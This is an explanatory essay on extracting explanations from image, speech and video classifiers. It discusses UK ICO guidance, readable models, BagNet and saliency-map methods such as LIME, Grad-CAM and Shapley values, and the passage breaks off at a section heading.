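# Building AI systems so that explanations can be extracted: image classification, speech recognition and anomaly detection

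## Six kinds of explanation and why images, speech and video are singled out

Explainable AI is the part of machine learning that deals with giving people reasons for a system's outputs. Some systems are easy to explain. For example, a bank that scores loan applicants by adding points for income and subtracting points for missed payments can show an applicant the calculation. Software that sorts photographs or transcribes speech is seldom this simple, so researchers either try to work out afterwards why it produced a given output or design it to be easier to explain from the start.

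In May 2020, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published official advice called *Explaining decisions made with AI*. The advice generally favours models that a person can understand. But *Task 3*, the chapter on building a system, says such models may not be feasible for classifying images, recognising speech or detecting anomalies in video footage, where "the most effective machine learning approaches are likely to be opaque".

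The ICO singles out images, speech and video because models for these uses have hundreds of thousands or even millions of dimensions, each being one quantity that the model works with. At that scale, the ICO says, conventional methods of interpretation no longer apply. This reason is easiest to test with photographs.

The claim has two parts. The first is that opaque models are the most accurate, and the second is that an organisation may have no workable readable alternative. If a readable model came within a percentage point of the best opaque one, the first part would remain true, but the second would be much harder to defend. Even if both parts hold, the ICO expects an organisation that chooses an opaque model to build it so that several kinds of explanation can be extracted from it.

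### The six types

The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* sets out the six kinds of explanation. Suppose a hospital scans the back of a patient's eye, and software classifies the scan as needing urgent treatment. The right-hand column below shows what each kind might contain in that case.

| Explanation type | What it covers | For the eye scan |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons that led to the decision, in accessible language | Fluid under the retina counted heavily towards "urgent" |
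| Responsibility | Who develops, manages and runs the system, and whom to contact for a human review | The supplier, the clinical lead, and where to ask for a second opinion |
| Data | What data went into the decision, and how | This scan and its date; the clinics whose scans the developers used for training |
| Fairness | What the organisation did to keep decisions unbiased, and whether this person received equitable treatment | How often the software misses disease in patients of different ages or ethnic groups |
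| Safety and performance | What the organisation did to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust | The rates of missed and needless referrals in testing |
| Impact | How the organisation considered and monitors the effects on the person and on society | What an urgent referral means for the patient, and for everyone else on the waiting list |

Each type has a process-based form, which shows that the organisation followed good practice in designing and running the system, and an outcome-based form, which explains a particular result. For example, the hospital's process-based explanation of safety and performance would include the accuracy rate from testing and how staff watch for a decline. Its outcome-based explanation would include assurance that the software ran properly on this patient's scan, along with the uncertainty of the result. The ICO accepts that nobody may be able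 to guarantee accuracy for an individual. It also concedes that responsibility explanations are, strictly speaking, entirely process-based, but it still wants the patient to know how to get a review and how long one takes.

Five of the six types of explanation can be drawn from records and test results. A hospital that bought the software without being able to see inside it could still name the people responsible for it, list the data the supplier declared, measure errors for each group, and consider the effect on waiting lists. The rationale explanation is the exception because it has to account for how the parts of the model produced a particular answer from a particular scan. The ICO describes this work as looking "under the hood" and adds that the findings also help with the fairness explanation and the safety and performance explanation.

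The eye scan shows why it would help. If the clinic with the sickest patients used an unusual make of camera, the trained software might respond to the marks this camera leaves on an image. Test results from the same clinics would look excellent, but someone who could see what the software was responding to would know not to trust those results at another hospital. The same applies to fairness. The ICO wants designers to watch for hidden proxies for discriminatory features in the trained model, and comparing error rates may reveal a problem without identifying its cause.

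The ICO says a rationale explanation has two main purposes, which are to let people challenge a decision and to let them change their behaviour to get a better one next time. The second purpose suits loans better than medical scans, because patients can't alter their retinas to get a different result. For images, speech and video, a rationale is mostly useful for finding out whether the answer is wrong.

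### What is inside a model

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several categories, here "urgent" or "not urgent". Developers start with a formula that has many adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than writing the rules by hand. They run the formula on thousands of scans that doctors have already classified, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This process is called training, and the formula with its final weights is called the model.

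The simplest formula is a weighted sum. If a technician has measured the thickness of the fluid (x₁), the number of small bleeds (x₂) and the patient's age (x₃), the model might compute

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

and mark the scan as urgent when the score is above zero. Here b is one more adjustable number, which sets the starting point. Anyone can read such a model. If w₁ is 0.02 per micrometre and the fluid is 150 micrometres thick, the fluid added 3 points to the score, and it would have added 3 points for any other patient with the same amount.

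A neural network chains a great many of these sums together. One unit of the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then bends the result, most simply by replacing any negative value with zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A layer is a row of such units, often hundreds or thousands, that take the same inputs but have different weights. The layer's outputs, called activations, become the inputs of the next layer, and the last layer gives a score for each category. Without the bend, any stack of layers would reduce algebraically to a single weighted sum. The bend makes the effect of one input depend on the values of the others, so a reader can no longer find the effect of 150 micrometres of fluid in a single weight. There is also usually no technician to supply such measurements. The inputs are the raw points of the image, and whatever corresponds to "fluid" has to arise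 somewhere in the layers, if it arises at all.

The ICO's *Annexe 2*, a catalogue of techniques, attributes the low readability of neural networks to these two properties, extreme non-linearity and high-dimensional inputs, and treats such networks as the prime example of a "black box". The ICO uses that term for any system whose inner workings and rationale are opaque or inaccessible to human understanding. A hospital could inspect every weight in the network and still not understand how it reaches its results.

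### Reading a model and explaining it from outside

Explanations differ in how much of the model they cover. A local explanation covers one output, such as why the model classified this scan as urgent. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, including which findings generally push scans towards "urgent" and how they interact. The patient wants a local explanation, while an auditor or the hospital's purchasing committee mostly wants a global one. The ICO puts local explanations first because its main concern is the person affected, but it calls global ones just as important, partly because people often need to understand the whole system before they can explain a single case accurately.

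Explanations also differ in where they come from. A readable model serves as its own explanation. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is fluid under the retina and, if so, whether it is thicker than 100 micrometres. The questions a case passes through, from first to last, are the reasons for its answer. Researchers call such models inherently interpretable, though some are more interpretable than others. The ICO points out that people reason with only a few variables at a time, so a tree with thousands of questions loses much of its local as well as its global explainability.

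A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to explain a finished model. The ICO describes three ways of getting one. An analyst can change the input, for example by blanking out a patch of the scan, and record how much the score changes. They can also probe the model interactively, one case at a time, or build a proxy, a small readable model trained to imitate the answers of the large opaque one. Analysts can also study a black box's layers and features piece by piece, which the ICO counts as an internal explanation even though the model as a whole stays unreadable.

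Any explanation produced from outside a model can misdescribe it. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. The ICO calls this "fidelity" and suggests it as the primary goal when explaining a black box. It warns that supplementary tools are often imperfect approximations and that relying heavily on them may mislead. It says organisations should explain this plainly to staff and to the people affected.

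The ICO's chapter sets two different standards for faithfulness. In the main text the ICO asks for an accurate approximation of the system's behaviour, but in the checklist it asks for a close approximation of the logic behind that behaviour, which is much harder to achieve. A small proxy tree might agree with the hospital's network on 95 scans out of 100. For the other five, it gives reasons for an answer that the network never gave. Its reasons can be wrong for the 95 as well. If fluid and the unusual camera go together in the hospital's data, a tree that tests for fluid will reproduce the answers of a network that responds to the camera. A patient who wants to contest the referral needs the network's reasons, which this tree does not provide.

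### Which techniques count as readable, and when a black box is acceptable

The ICO classes eleven common techniques as "broadly interpretable" and four as "broadly black box". Five of the interpretable techniques are weighted sums or extensions of them: linear, logistic and regularised regression, generalised linear models and generalised additive models. Decision trees and rule lists use if-then rules. The supersparse linear integer model (SLIM) is a scorecard simple enough for a clinician to complete by hand. Naïve Bayes evaluates the evidence from each feature separately and multiplies the results. K-nearest neighbour and case-based reasoning classify a new case by its similarity to known cases.

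The other column lists neural networks, support vector machines (which separate two classes with a boundary in a high-dimensional space), random forests, and ensemble methods (techniques that combine several models into one).

These labels are rough. The ICO acknowledges that the readability of regressions and trees depends on how many input features they handle. A random forest is made up entirely of decision trees, but it is not in the readable column, largely because it can contain thousands of them. The ICO lists image recognition among the uses of k-nearest neighbour, a readable technique, but cautions that it works best on smaller datasets and that its explanations are more convincing when there are few features. Case-based reasoning is also in the readable column, but researchers have since built neural networks that classify by comparison with stored examples, and these belong in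 both columns.

The ICO wants an organisation that plans to use a black box to consider the potential impacts and risks beforehand, and to satisfy itself that the use case and its own resources support responsible design. The organisation must also have supplementary tools that explain the system well enough for its domain, so that it can mitigate the risks and give the people affected meaningful information about the rationale for any outcome. It should also record how it decided to use a black box. The requirement for supplementary tools is the most demanding, because it can be met only if faithful tools exist for the model.

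The kind of data also matters. For social and demographic data, which the ICO defines to include measurements of human behaviour, organisations should give priority to readable models and avoid black boxes. For biological and physical data, the ICO accepts more complex systems, but only for scientific insight or for operational functions such as steering a vehicle by camera. In high-impact uses, it wants safety and performance to weigh heavily in the choice. An eye scan is biological data, but a referral based on one is neither a scientific insight nor quite an operational function. Video is harder because two considerations conflict, and the ICO does not say which should take priority. Footage of passengers in a station records human behaviour, which calls for a readable model, but the same chapter doubts that readable models are feasible for three uses, including anomaly detection in video.

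The ICO found that some banks and insurers use an interpretable model for decisions about customers and train an opaque "challenger" model on the same data, to measure how much accuracy they give up or to find useful features. The ICO permits this if the firm documents it, and holds the challenger to the same standard of explanation once its results influence actual decisions.

### The legal position

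The 2020 guidance is not a statutory code, so an organisation does not break the law just by departing from it. The binding duties are in the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR). As Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (2026), the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK GDPR's Article 22 on automated decisions with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. Article 22 generally prohibited such decisions, with narrow exceptions, whereas the new articles mostly permit them, subject to safeguards. Articles 22A to 22D cover a decision only if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and, in the words of the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, "there is no meaningful human involvement".

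Much therefore depends on the doctor who checks the scan. The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026. According to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026), the draft requires a human reviewer to look at every decision, rather than make spot checks, while it can still be changed. The reviewer must also have the power to change it and enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations. A review by a doctor who does not know why the software flagged a scan might therefore not count as meaningful involvement, in which case the rules on automated decisions would apply. The hospital would then have to give the patient information about the specific factors behind the decision, in addition to a general privacy notice. Health data is also subject to stricter conditions, such as the patient's explicit consent.

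The ICO had published neither the final guidance nor a statutory code by mid-November 2026. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require it to write a code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* said the final guidance was due in the summer and the code was not expected to take effect until 2027. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (13 November 2026) still described both as forthcoming. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026 with the same role and powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), but the old initials remain in use.

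The EU kept the older wording, which lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In February 2025, its Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that this entitles them to a genuine explanation of the logic and the result, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. British courts may consider the judgment but do not have to follow it.

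## Classifying photographs by adding up pixels or patches

A weighted sum is the simplest readable model, and a developer can apply one directly to a photograph. A digital image is a grid of points called pixels, and a computer stores the brightness of each pixel as a number. The model computes one weighted sum of these numbers for each category and chooses the category with the highest total.

This model has two of the three properties that the ICO says make weighted sums easy to read. It is linear, because each extra unit of brightness at a given point changes the score by the same amount. It is also monotonic, because extra brightness at that point always moves the score in the same direction. It is not sparse, because it has too many features for a person to see what each one does.

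### Counting the inputs

The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection for testing classifiers, are 28 by 28 pixels. A colour photograph needs three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Sound and video need even more numbers.

| Input | Calculation | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 28 × 28 | 784 |
| Colour photograph | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |
| 30 seconds of speech | 30 × 16,000 samples a second | 480,000 |
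| 10 seconds of colour video | 10 × 25 frames a second × 150,528 | 37,632,000 |

Each category needs its own set of weights, so a weighted sum that sorts these photographs into 1,000 categories has about 150 million weights.

The ICO's figure of "hundreds of thousands or even millions of dimensions" is therefore about right. However, the ICO is wrong to say in its guidance that the number of dimensions grows exponentially. The number of inputs grows in proportion to the number of pixels or the length of the recording. Doubling both the width and the height of a photograph quadruples the number of inputs, and doubling the length of a video doubles it.

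The number of possible images does grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If each input can take 256 values, every additional input multiplies the total by 256. The total is a number with 1,889 digits for the digit images and more than 362,000 digits for the photographs. No training collection can contain more than a tiny fraction of the possible images, so a classifier has to rely on what a new photograph has in common with the old ones. This is hard for a weighted sum of pixels, for reasons that have little to do with its size.

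### Named words and nameless pixels

A model can have many inputs and still be readable. Suppose a spam filter has one input for each of 100,000 words, and training has set all but 50 of the weights to zero. Anyone could print those 50 words on a page and see how much each one adds to the spam score. The ICO's own catalogue of techniques supports this, since it recommends naïve Bayes for uses with very many features, such as spam filtering, and still rates it as highly interpretable.

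The filter is readable because "unsubscribe" means much the same thing in every email. But the pixel in row 90, column 40 might show a dog's ear in one photograph and sky in the next. Its weight determines how extra brightness at that point changes the score for "dog", which isn't a reason to think the picture contains a dog. Setting most of the weights to zero wouldn't make the classifier readable. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, ask whether anyone would find a classifier of natural images interpretable if it used only a few pixels. They conclude that sparsity generally doesn't make models of photographs readable, though it usually helps with tabular data.

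Rudin and colleagues distinguish tabular data, where each feature means something by itself (a patient's age, or the number of past strokes), from raw data such as images and text, where a single pixel, bit or word is "not useful on its own". *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) also groups text with images, and notes that some recognised interpretable models can't be applied directly to either. This seems too strict for text. Word order matters in a phrase like "not bad", but a spam filter can work fairly well by counting words, and its user can read the list of words.

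### Why a weighted sum cannot recognise a shape

The problem appears in images of only four pixels, where 1 is white and 0 is black. Each image shows either a diagonal or a vertical stripe, in white on black or black on white.

| Image | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Diagonal, negative | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stripe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
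| Stripe, negative | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Call an image x and its negative 1 − x, since every 1 becomes a 0 and vice versa. A weighted sum gives the image the score

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and if we add the score of the negative, all the terms that depend on the image cancel:

f(x) + f(1 − x) = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ + 2b

The right-hand side contains only weights, so the total is the same for every image. Suppose a working model gave both diagonals a score above zero and both stripes a score below zero. The two diagonal scores would add up to a positive number and the two stripe scores to a negative one. But the two totals have to be equal, so no such model exists. Using a different cut-off, larger images or more training data makes no difference.

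In real photographs, a dark crow against a bright sky isn't the exact negative of a white gull against a dark cliff, so a weighted sum of pixels can do better than chance. For example, it can learn that photographs of aeroplanes tend to be blue at the top. But it can't learn to recognise a shape that stays the same when the brightness changes.

In the example, each pixel is white in exactly one of the two diagonals and exactly one of the two stripes, so by itself it carries no information about the shape. The information is in whether two pixels match. A neural network can compute this with two of the units described earlier, which replace negative values with zero:

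max(0, x₁ − x₃) + max(0, x₃ − x₁)

Here x₁ is the top left pixel and x₃ the bottom left. The result is 1 for both diagonals and 0 for both stripes. This network is easy to read because it checks whether the two left-hand pixels differ. A network for photographs is much harder to read because training stacks a huge number of such combinations, and none of them has a name.

### Decision trees and nearest neighbours

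A decision tree can handle combinations of pixels, but it tests them one at a time. In the four-pixel example, whichever pixel the tree tests first, one diagonal and one stripe remain in each branch, so the first test alone does not improve the classification. A second test can then separate them, so a suitable tree exists. But a training procedure that picks the most useful single test at each step would have no basis for choosing the first one.

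A decision tree short enough to read uses very little of a full-sized photograph. If each case passes through 20 tests, the answer depends on at most 20 of the photograph's 150,528 numbers. If the dog had sat slightly further to the left, those tests would have fallen on different parts of it. Training trees to imitate the answers of neural networks makes the trees more accurate, but Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, say that they are still much less accurate than the networks on big collections of photographs.

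A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training images and gives a new image the category of the one most similar to it. The simplest measure of similarity adds up the differences between corresponding pixels, but it is very sensitive to position. If a digit "1" is a white line 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide on a black background, moving it one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels, because 20 turn black and 20 turn white. A completely black image differs from the original "1" in only 20 pixels, so by this measure it is the closer match. A line three pixels wide has the same problem once it moves by two pixels. Centring the digits, as MNIST does, removes much of the difficulty, but there is no equivalent way to centre a photograph of a street.

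Comparing photographs pixel by pixel also weakens the classifier's explanation. The classifier can show the user the stored photograph that determined the answer, but this seems like a better reason than it is, because people compare photographs by what is in them. A photograph of a dog on a lawn may be closest to one of a horse on a lawn because both are mostly green.

### What a reader is supposed to follow

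Whether these models count as readable depends on what the reader must be able to follow. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes three things people mean by a transparent model.

The strictest requirement is that a person, given the input and the weights, can work through every calculation in the model in a reasonable time. At one multiplication a second, without breaks, a person would need about 42 hours to score a photograph for one category and nearly five years for 1,000 categories. Lipton accepts that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks people's abilities are limited enough that this doesn't matter very much. He also points out that a decision tree can be enormous even though each case passes through only a few of its tests, so a person might be able to follow one answer but not the whole model.

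A weaker standard is that each input, weight and calculation in the model makes sense separately. The blood pressure test in a medical decision tree meets it. Lipton notes that this standard requires inputs that people can interpret individually, which rules out some heavily processed features. I would say the pixel model fails this standard too. Lipton regards raw inputs as intuitively meaningful, and in a sense they are, since people know what a pixel measures, but knowing that a number records the redness of one point doesn't tell anyone why it should count towards "dog".

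Lipton's last standard concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution. Deep neural networks (those with many layers) have no such guarantee, and researchers don't fully understand why their training works well in practice. The weighted sum of pixels is a linear model, so it meets this standard, but that doesn't explain why it mistook a particular dog for a horse.

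*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses "algorithmic transparency" in a slightly different sense, to mean understanding the procedure a finished model follows to produce its output. Nearest neighbours meets that definition because its procedure is so simple, even if the similarities it finds make no sense to a person.

Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. Nobody can follow a whole linear model if it has too many inputs. Using elaborate features instead of raw data can improve its accuracy but makes its parts harder to understand.

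### Whether readable models have to be less accurate

The failure of simple models on pixels seems to support the common belief that more readable models are less accurate. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known critic of this belief. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for readability. Her argument mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, where she says complex classifiers often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules if the data is properly prepared.

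One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It may need more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate. This shows that a long, secret formula can be no better than a few public rules, but it is weaker evidence about complex models than it seems. Rudin says that COMPAS wasn't produced by machine learning, and that its formula would probably be readable if the company published it.

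Rudin's other examples are more relevant. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models predicted just as well, and one of them won a prize. She also worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, where the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and trying again, which a comparison on a fixed dataset leaves out.

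Rudin took part in the work behind all three examples, so they aren't independent evidence, although she also cites a study of medical records in which logistic regression matched deep networks. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) have since tested 16 readable methods on 216 tabular datasets. They didn't compare these methods with black boxes, so their results can't settle whether the trade-off exists, but they cite an earlier study of generalised additive models as strong evidence against it. For classification, they found no stable ranking of the readable methods, and the best one varied from dataset to dataset. An organisation that finds one readable model inaccurate therefore can't conclude much about the others. Trying the others may take time, because the methods that search for very small models took considerably longer to train.

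Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate, readable models to exist. When data is limited, many different models often perform about equally well. She calls these the Rashomon set, and argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can read. She suspects large, varied sets are common, because very different algorithms often reach similar accuracy on the same table of data.

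That last observation doesn't hold for photographs. Rudin says that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, and that the choice of algorithm does affect performance on images and speech. Her argument therefore gives little reason to expect an accurate short rule list over pixels. She doesn't claim that one exists, and writes that "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense".

Rudin instead changes what readability means. Experts who explain how they identified a bird point to parts of the picture and say why those parts matter, and she wants networks that reason in the same way. Her main example, a network that compares parts of an image with stored examples, was about as accurate as the ordinary network her colleagues derived it from. Rudin and colleagues later distinguished fully interpretable models, whose entire calculation a person can understand, from partially interpretable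 ones. The networks they recommend for images are partially interpretable, and this is the kind of interpretability they mean when they write that many computer vision techniques gain interpretability without losing accuracy.

Rudin's argument is compatible with the ICO's view that "straightforwardly interpretable" systems may not be feasible for images, but she differs in rejecting the idea that an ordinary black box is the only alternative. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Interpretable machine learning* (2020), a briefing for the UK Parliament, describes a similar middle course, in which developers split a system into stages and make the most influential ones readable. The briefing also reports the concern that restricting developers to readable techniques would limit what the technology can do. Lipton shares some of this concern, writing that a transparent model might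 win doctors' trust today but hinder the longer-term goal of better health care.

Rudin proposes that an organisation introducing a black box should have to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. Adding this figure to the record the ICO already asks for would make the choice of a black box much easier to check.

### BagNet: adding up patches

Brendel and Bethge's model, BagNet, keeps the weighted sum but replaces the pixels with image patches, which are more meaningful. Its name comes from the "bag-of-features" classifiers that were common before deep learning. These counted how often certain small visual patterns occurred in an image and ignored where they were, much as a spam filter counts words and ignores their order.

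BagNet works as follows:

1. It divides the photograph into small overlapping square patches. Brendel and Bethge tried patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide.
2. A neural network converts each patch into 2,048 features, without access to anything outside the patch.
3. A weighted sum of those features gives the patch a score for each of the 1,000 categories.
4. The score of the whole photograph for a category is the average of its patch scores.

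In symbols, if there are N patches and s(p) is the score of patch p for "dog", then

score for "dog" = (s(p₁) + s(p₂) + … + s(p_N)) / N

A final step converts the scores into probabilities. Because the score is a simple average, anyone can say exactly how much each patch contributed to it. Colouring each patch by its score produces a heat map that is part of the model's own calculation, whereas most heat maps are post-hoc explanations. (B-cos networks, a later design, extend the idea by making the calculation for each image equivalent to one weighted sum.)

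Brendel and Bethge tested BagNet on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the model's five highest-scoring ones.

| Model | Largest area it analyses together | Correct within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Older bag-of-features models | Small patches | Up to 75% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 0.6% of the image | 80.5% |
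| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 2.2% of the image | 87.6% |
| VGG-16, an ordinary network | The whole image | 90.1% |

With 17-pixel patches, BagNet matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that helped start the boom in deep learning. With 33-pixel patches, it came within 2.5 percentage points of VGG-16. But VGG-16 was no longer among the best networks in 2019, and today's make far fewer mistakes, so an organisation choosing BagNet now would give up more accuracy than the table suggests. BagNet was also slower, processing about 155 images a second compared with 570 for the standard network on which Brendel and Bethge based it.

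The patches reveal mistakes that accuracy figures do not show. Brendel and Bethge searched for the patches that counted most towards each category. For the tench, a large fish, they often found human fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up as a trophy in photographs. BagNet also classified a picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple, and the most influential patches showed the edges of a green cucumber. A hospital could use the same method to check whether its software relies on marks left by a particular camera. Researchers have also used BagNet's patches to test models that identify birds by named attributes.

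### What BagNet leaves unexplained, and what it cannot represent

BagNet does not show how a patch gets its score. A 33-by-33-pixel patch contains 3,267 numbers, and the network that turns them into 2,048 features is as opaque as any other. The heat map shows that a patch counted towards "tench", but Brendel and Bethge concluded that the fingers were responsible by looking at many such patches themselves. They acknowledge this limitation and define interpretability, for their purposes, as how evidence from small patches combines into a decision about the image.

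The model combines its patch scores in a very simple way. Brendel and Bethge found that they could replace each score with a yes or no, depending on whether it exceeded a well-chosen threshold, and lose only 3–4% in accuracy. The model can therefore come close to counting the patches that look like part of a dog.

Smaller patches make the explanation more precise, because the reader has less of the image to search for the cause, but they also make the model less accurate. The patch size determines how much of the computation happens in the opaque part of the model. If the patch were as large as the photograph, BagNet would be an ordinary network, with no separate patch scores to add up.

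The other drawback is that BagNet ignores how distant parts of an image relate to one another. Brendel and Bethge give the example of a picture containing only five separate wheels. A model of this kind would give that picture a higher bicycle score than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

The proof about pixels also applies to patches. Suppose an image contains two arrows, too far apart for any patch to include both, and the task is to say whether they point in the same direction. Each arrow adds its own amount to the score regardless of the other. The scores for "both up" and "both down" must therefore have the same total as the scores for "left up, right down" and "left down, right up", because each total includes each arrow once pointing up and once pointing down. No cut-off can then put both scores in the first pair above it and both scores in the second pair below. For the same reason,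 BagNet can't compare the left lung with the right one in an X-ray, as a doctor might.

Brendel and Bethge argue that a model with this limitation does so well on ImageNet because the benchmark rarely requires more than local detail, and that ordinary networks also rely heavily on such detail. They scrambled the layout of photographs while roughly preserving their textures. People find many of the scrambled images very hard to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%.

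They also covered several parts of an image, one at a time and then all together. For BagNet, the combined effect on the score is exactly the sum of the individual effects if the parts are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart. It was less true of deeper and more accurate networks, which suggests that some of their advantage comes from relating distant parts of the image. The scrambling procedure doesn't work on those networks, so the evidence that layout matters little comes mostly from VGG-16.

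## Heat maps for image classifiers

Most organisations with an image classifier have an ordinary, already-trained network, and they want to know which parts of a photograph mattered to its answer. BagNet's heat map shows the patch scores it calculates to classify an image. An ordinary network has no patch scores, so a post-hoc method has to give each pixel or region an attribution, a score for how much it contributed to the output. Researchers also call heat maps of these attributions saliency maps.

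The ICO lists several of these methods, including LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, among the tools for explaining black boxes. It asks organisations whether testing has shown that such a tool informs people rather than misleads them.

### Hiding parts of the photograph

The most direct approach is to cover part of the photograph, run the network again and see how far the score falls. Local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME) does this with many regions at once:

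1. Software divides the photograph into perhaps 50 regions of similar colour and texture.
2. It makes about 1,000 copies and greys out a random selection of regions in each.
3. The network scores every copy for the category of interest, such as "dog".
4. The software fits a weighted sum to these scores, in which copies closer to the original count for more.
5. It colours each region by its weight in that sum.

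The weighted sum is

score ≈ c + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₀z₅₀

where z₁ is 1 if the first region is visible and 0 if it is grey. A large weight for the region with the dog's ear means that copies showing the ear tended to score higher for "dog". This sum is readable, unlike a weighted sum of pixels, because it has only 50 inputs and a person can see what each one contains. LIME needs nothing from the network except its scores, so it works with any classifier, and researchers have adapted it to sound recordings.

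The map depends on choices that have nothing to do with the network, such as how to divide the photograph and what to cover the regions with. A photograph of a dog with grey patches over it also looks unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the picture is strange, even if the hidden region didn't matter much.

### Following the slopes

Someone with access to the network's weights can use gradients instead. The gradient at a pixel measures how fast the score rises as that pixel gets slightly brighter. Training already works backwards through the layers to find how each weight affects the error. The same procedure can continue back to the pixels, so a single backward pass gives the gradients for all 150,528 numbers in a photograph.

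Plain gradient maps often look like scattered dots. They can also miss important features if the score has levelled off, because the slope is then zero. Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a black image and brightening it gradually into the photograph. It averages each pixel's slope along the way and multiplies the average by how much the pixel changed. The resulting attributions add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the black image's score.

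Grad-CAM uses slopes near the end of the network rather than at the pixels. It needs a convolutional network, which slides small sets of weights across the picture. Each set produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, showing where in the picture it responded. A late layer might have 512 feature maps, each 14 by 14. Grad-CAM averages the slopes of the "dog" score over each feature map A to get one number α for that map, and then computes

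heat = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + α₅₁₂A₅₁₂)

at each position. Software stretches the resulting grid over the photograph. Each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide, so the result is a smooth blob that can pick out the dog's head but not the outline of its ear.

### Passing the score back

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the final score and divides it among the units in the previous layer. Each of those units divides its share among its own inputs, and so on until the shares reach the pixels. In the basic rule, a unit divides its share in proportion to what each input added to its weighted sum. If a unit holds 0.8 of the score and its two inputs added 3 and 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.2.

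The rule becomes unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. If the inputs contributed 10 and −9, their shares of the unit's 0.8 are 8 and −7.2. A common variant adds a small number to the total before dividing, which keeps the shares from becoming too large.

Gradients and relevance propagation can give the same answer, although the methods look quite different. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, cite a proof that this variant of relevance propagation is equivalent to multiplying each pixel by its gradient if the network's only nonlinear step replaces negative values with zero and its sums have no constant term b.

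### Two eyes and Shapley values

Suppose a face detector gives a score of 0.9 if either eye is visible and 0 if neither is. Hiding either eye alone leaves the score at 0.9. A method that hides one region at a time therefore gives both eyes an importance of zero, even though the detector depends only on the eyes.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a group's winnings, avoid this result. To compute them, we start with every region hidden, reveal the regions one at a time, and record how much each one raises the score. We repeat this for every possible order, and a region's Shapley value is its average rise. The two eyes can be revealed in two orders. In both, the first eye revealed raises the score by 0.9 and the second adds nothing. Each eye therefore gets (0.9 + 0) / 2 = 0.45, and the two values add up to the score.

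Ten regions can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so the exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of regions grows. SHAP, a widely used software package, estimates the values from a sample of combinations, and for photographs it usually hides pixels in groups.

We can also apply the other methods to this detector. For gradients, let each eye's visibility range from 0 to 1, and let the score be 0.9 times the total visibility, with that total capped at 1.

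| Method | Each eye's attribution |
|---|---|
| Hide one eye at a time | 0 |
| Plain gradient | 0 |
| LIME, all four copies counting equally | 0.45 |
| LIME, weight halved for each hidden eye | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.45 |
| Shapley values | 0.45 |

All of these numbers are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. The zeros mean that the detector still finds a face when one eye is hidden, which doesn't show that it ignores eyes. Shapley values divide the score among the parts, so 0.45 is the left eye's share and not the amount the score would drop if that eye disappeared. LIME's values fall between the two, depending on how much weight the copy with both eyes hidden gets. Relevance propagation has no single result here because it depends on how the layers compute the score, as well as on the score itself.

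*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) describes a similar problem with categories. A map that highlights fur texture might explain why a network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu", but not why it chose "dog" over "cat". The user has to know which comparison the map makes, and a coloured picture doesn't show this.

### Randomising the network

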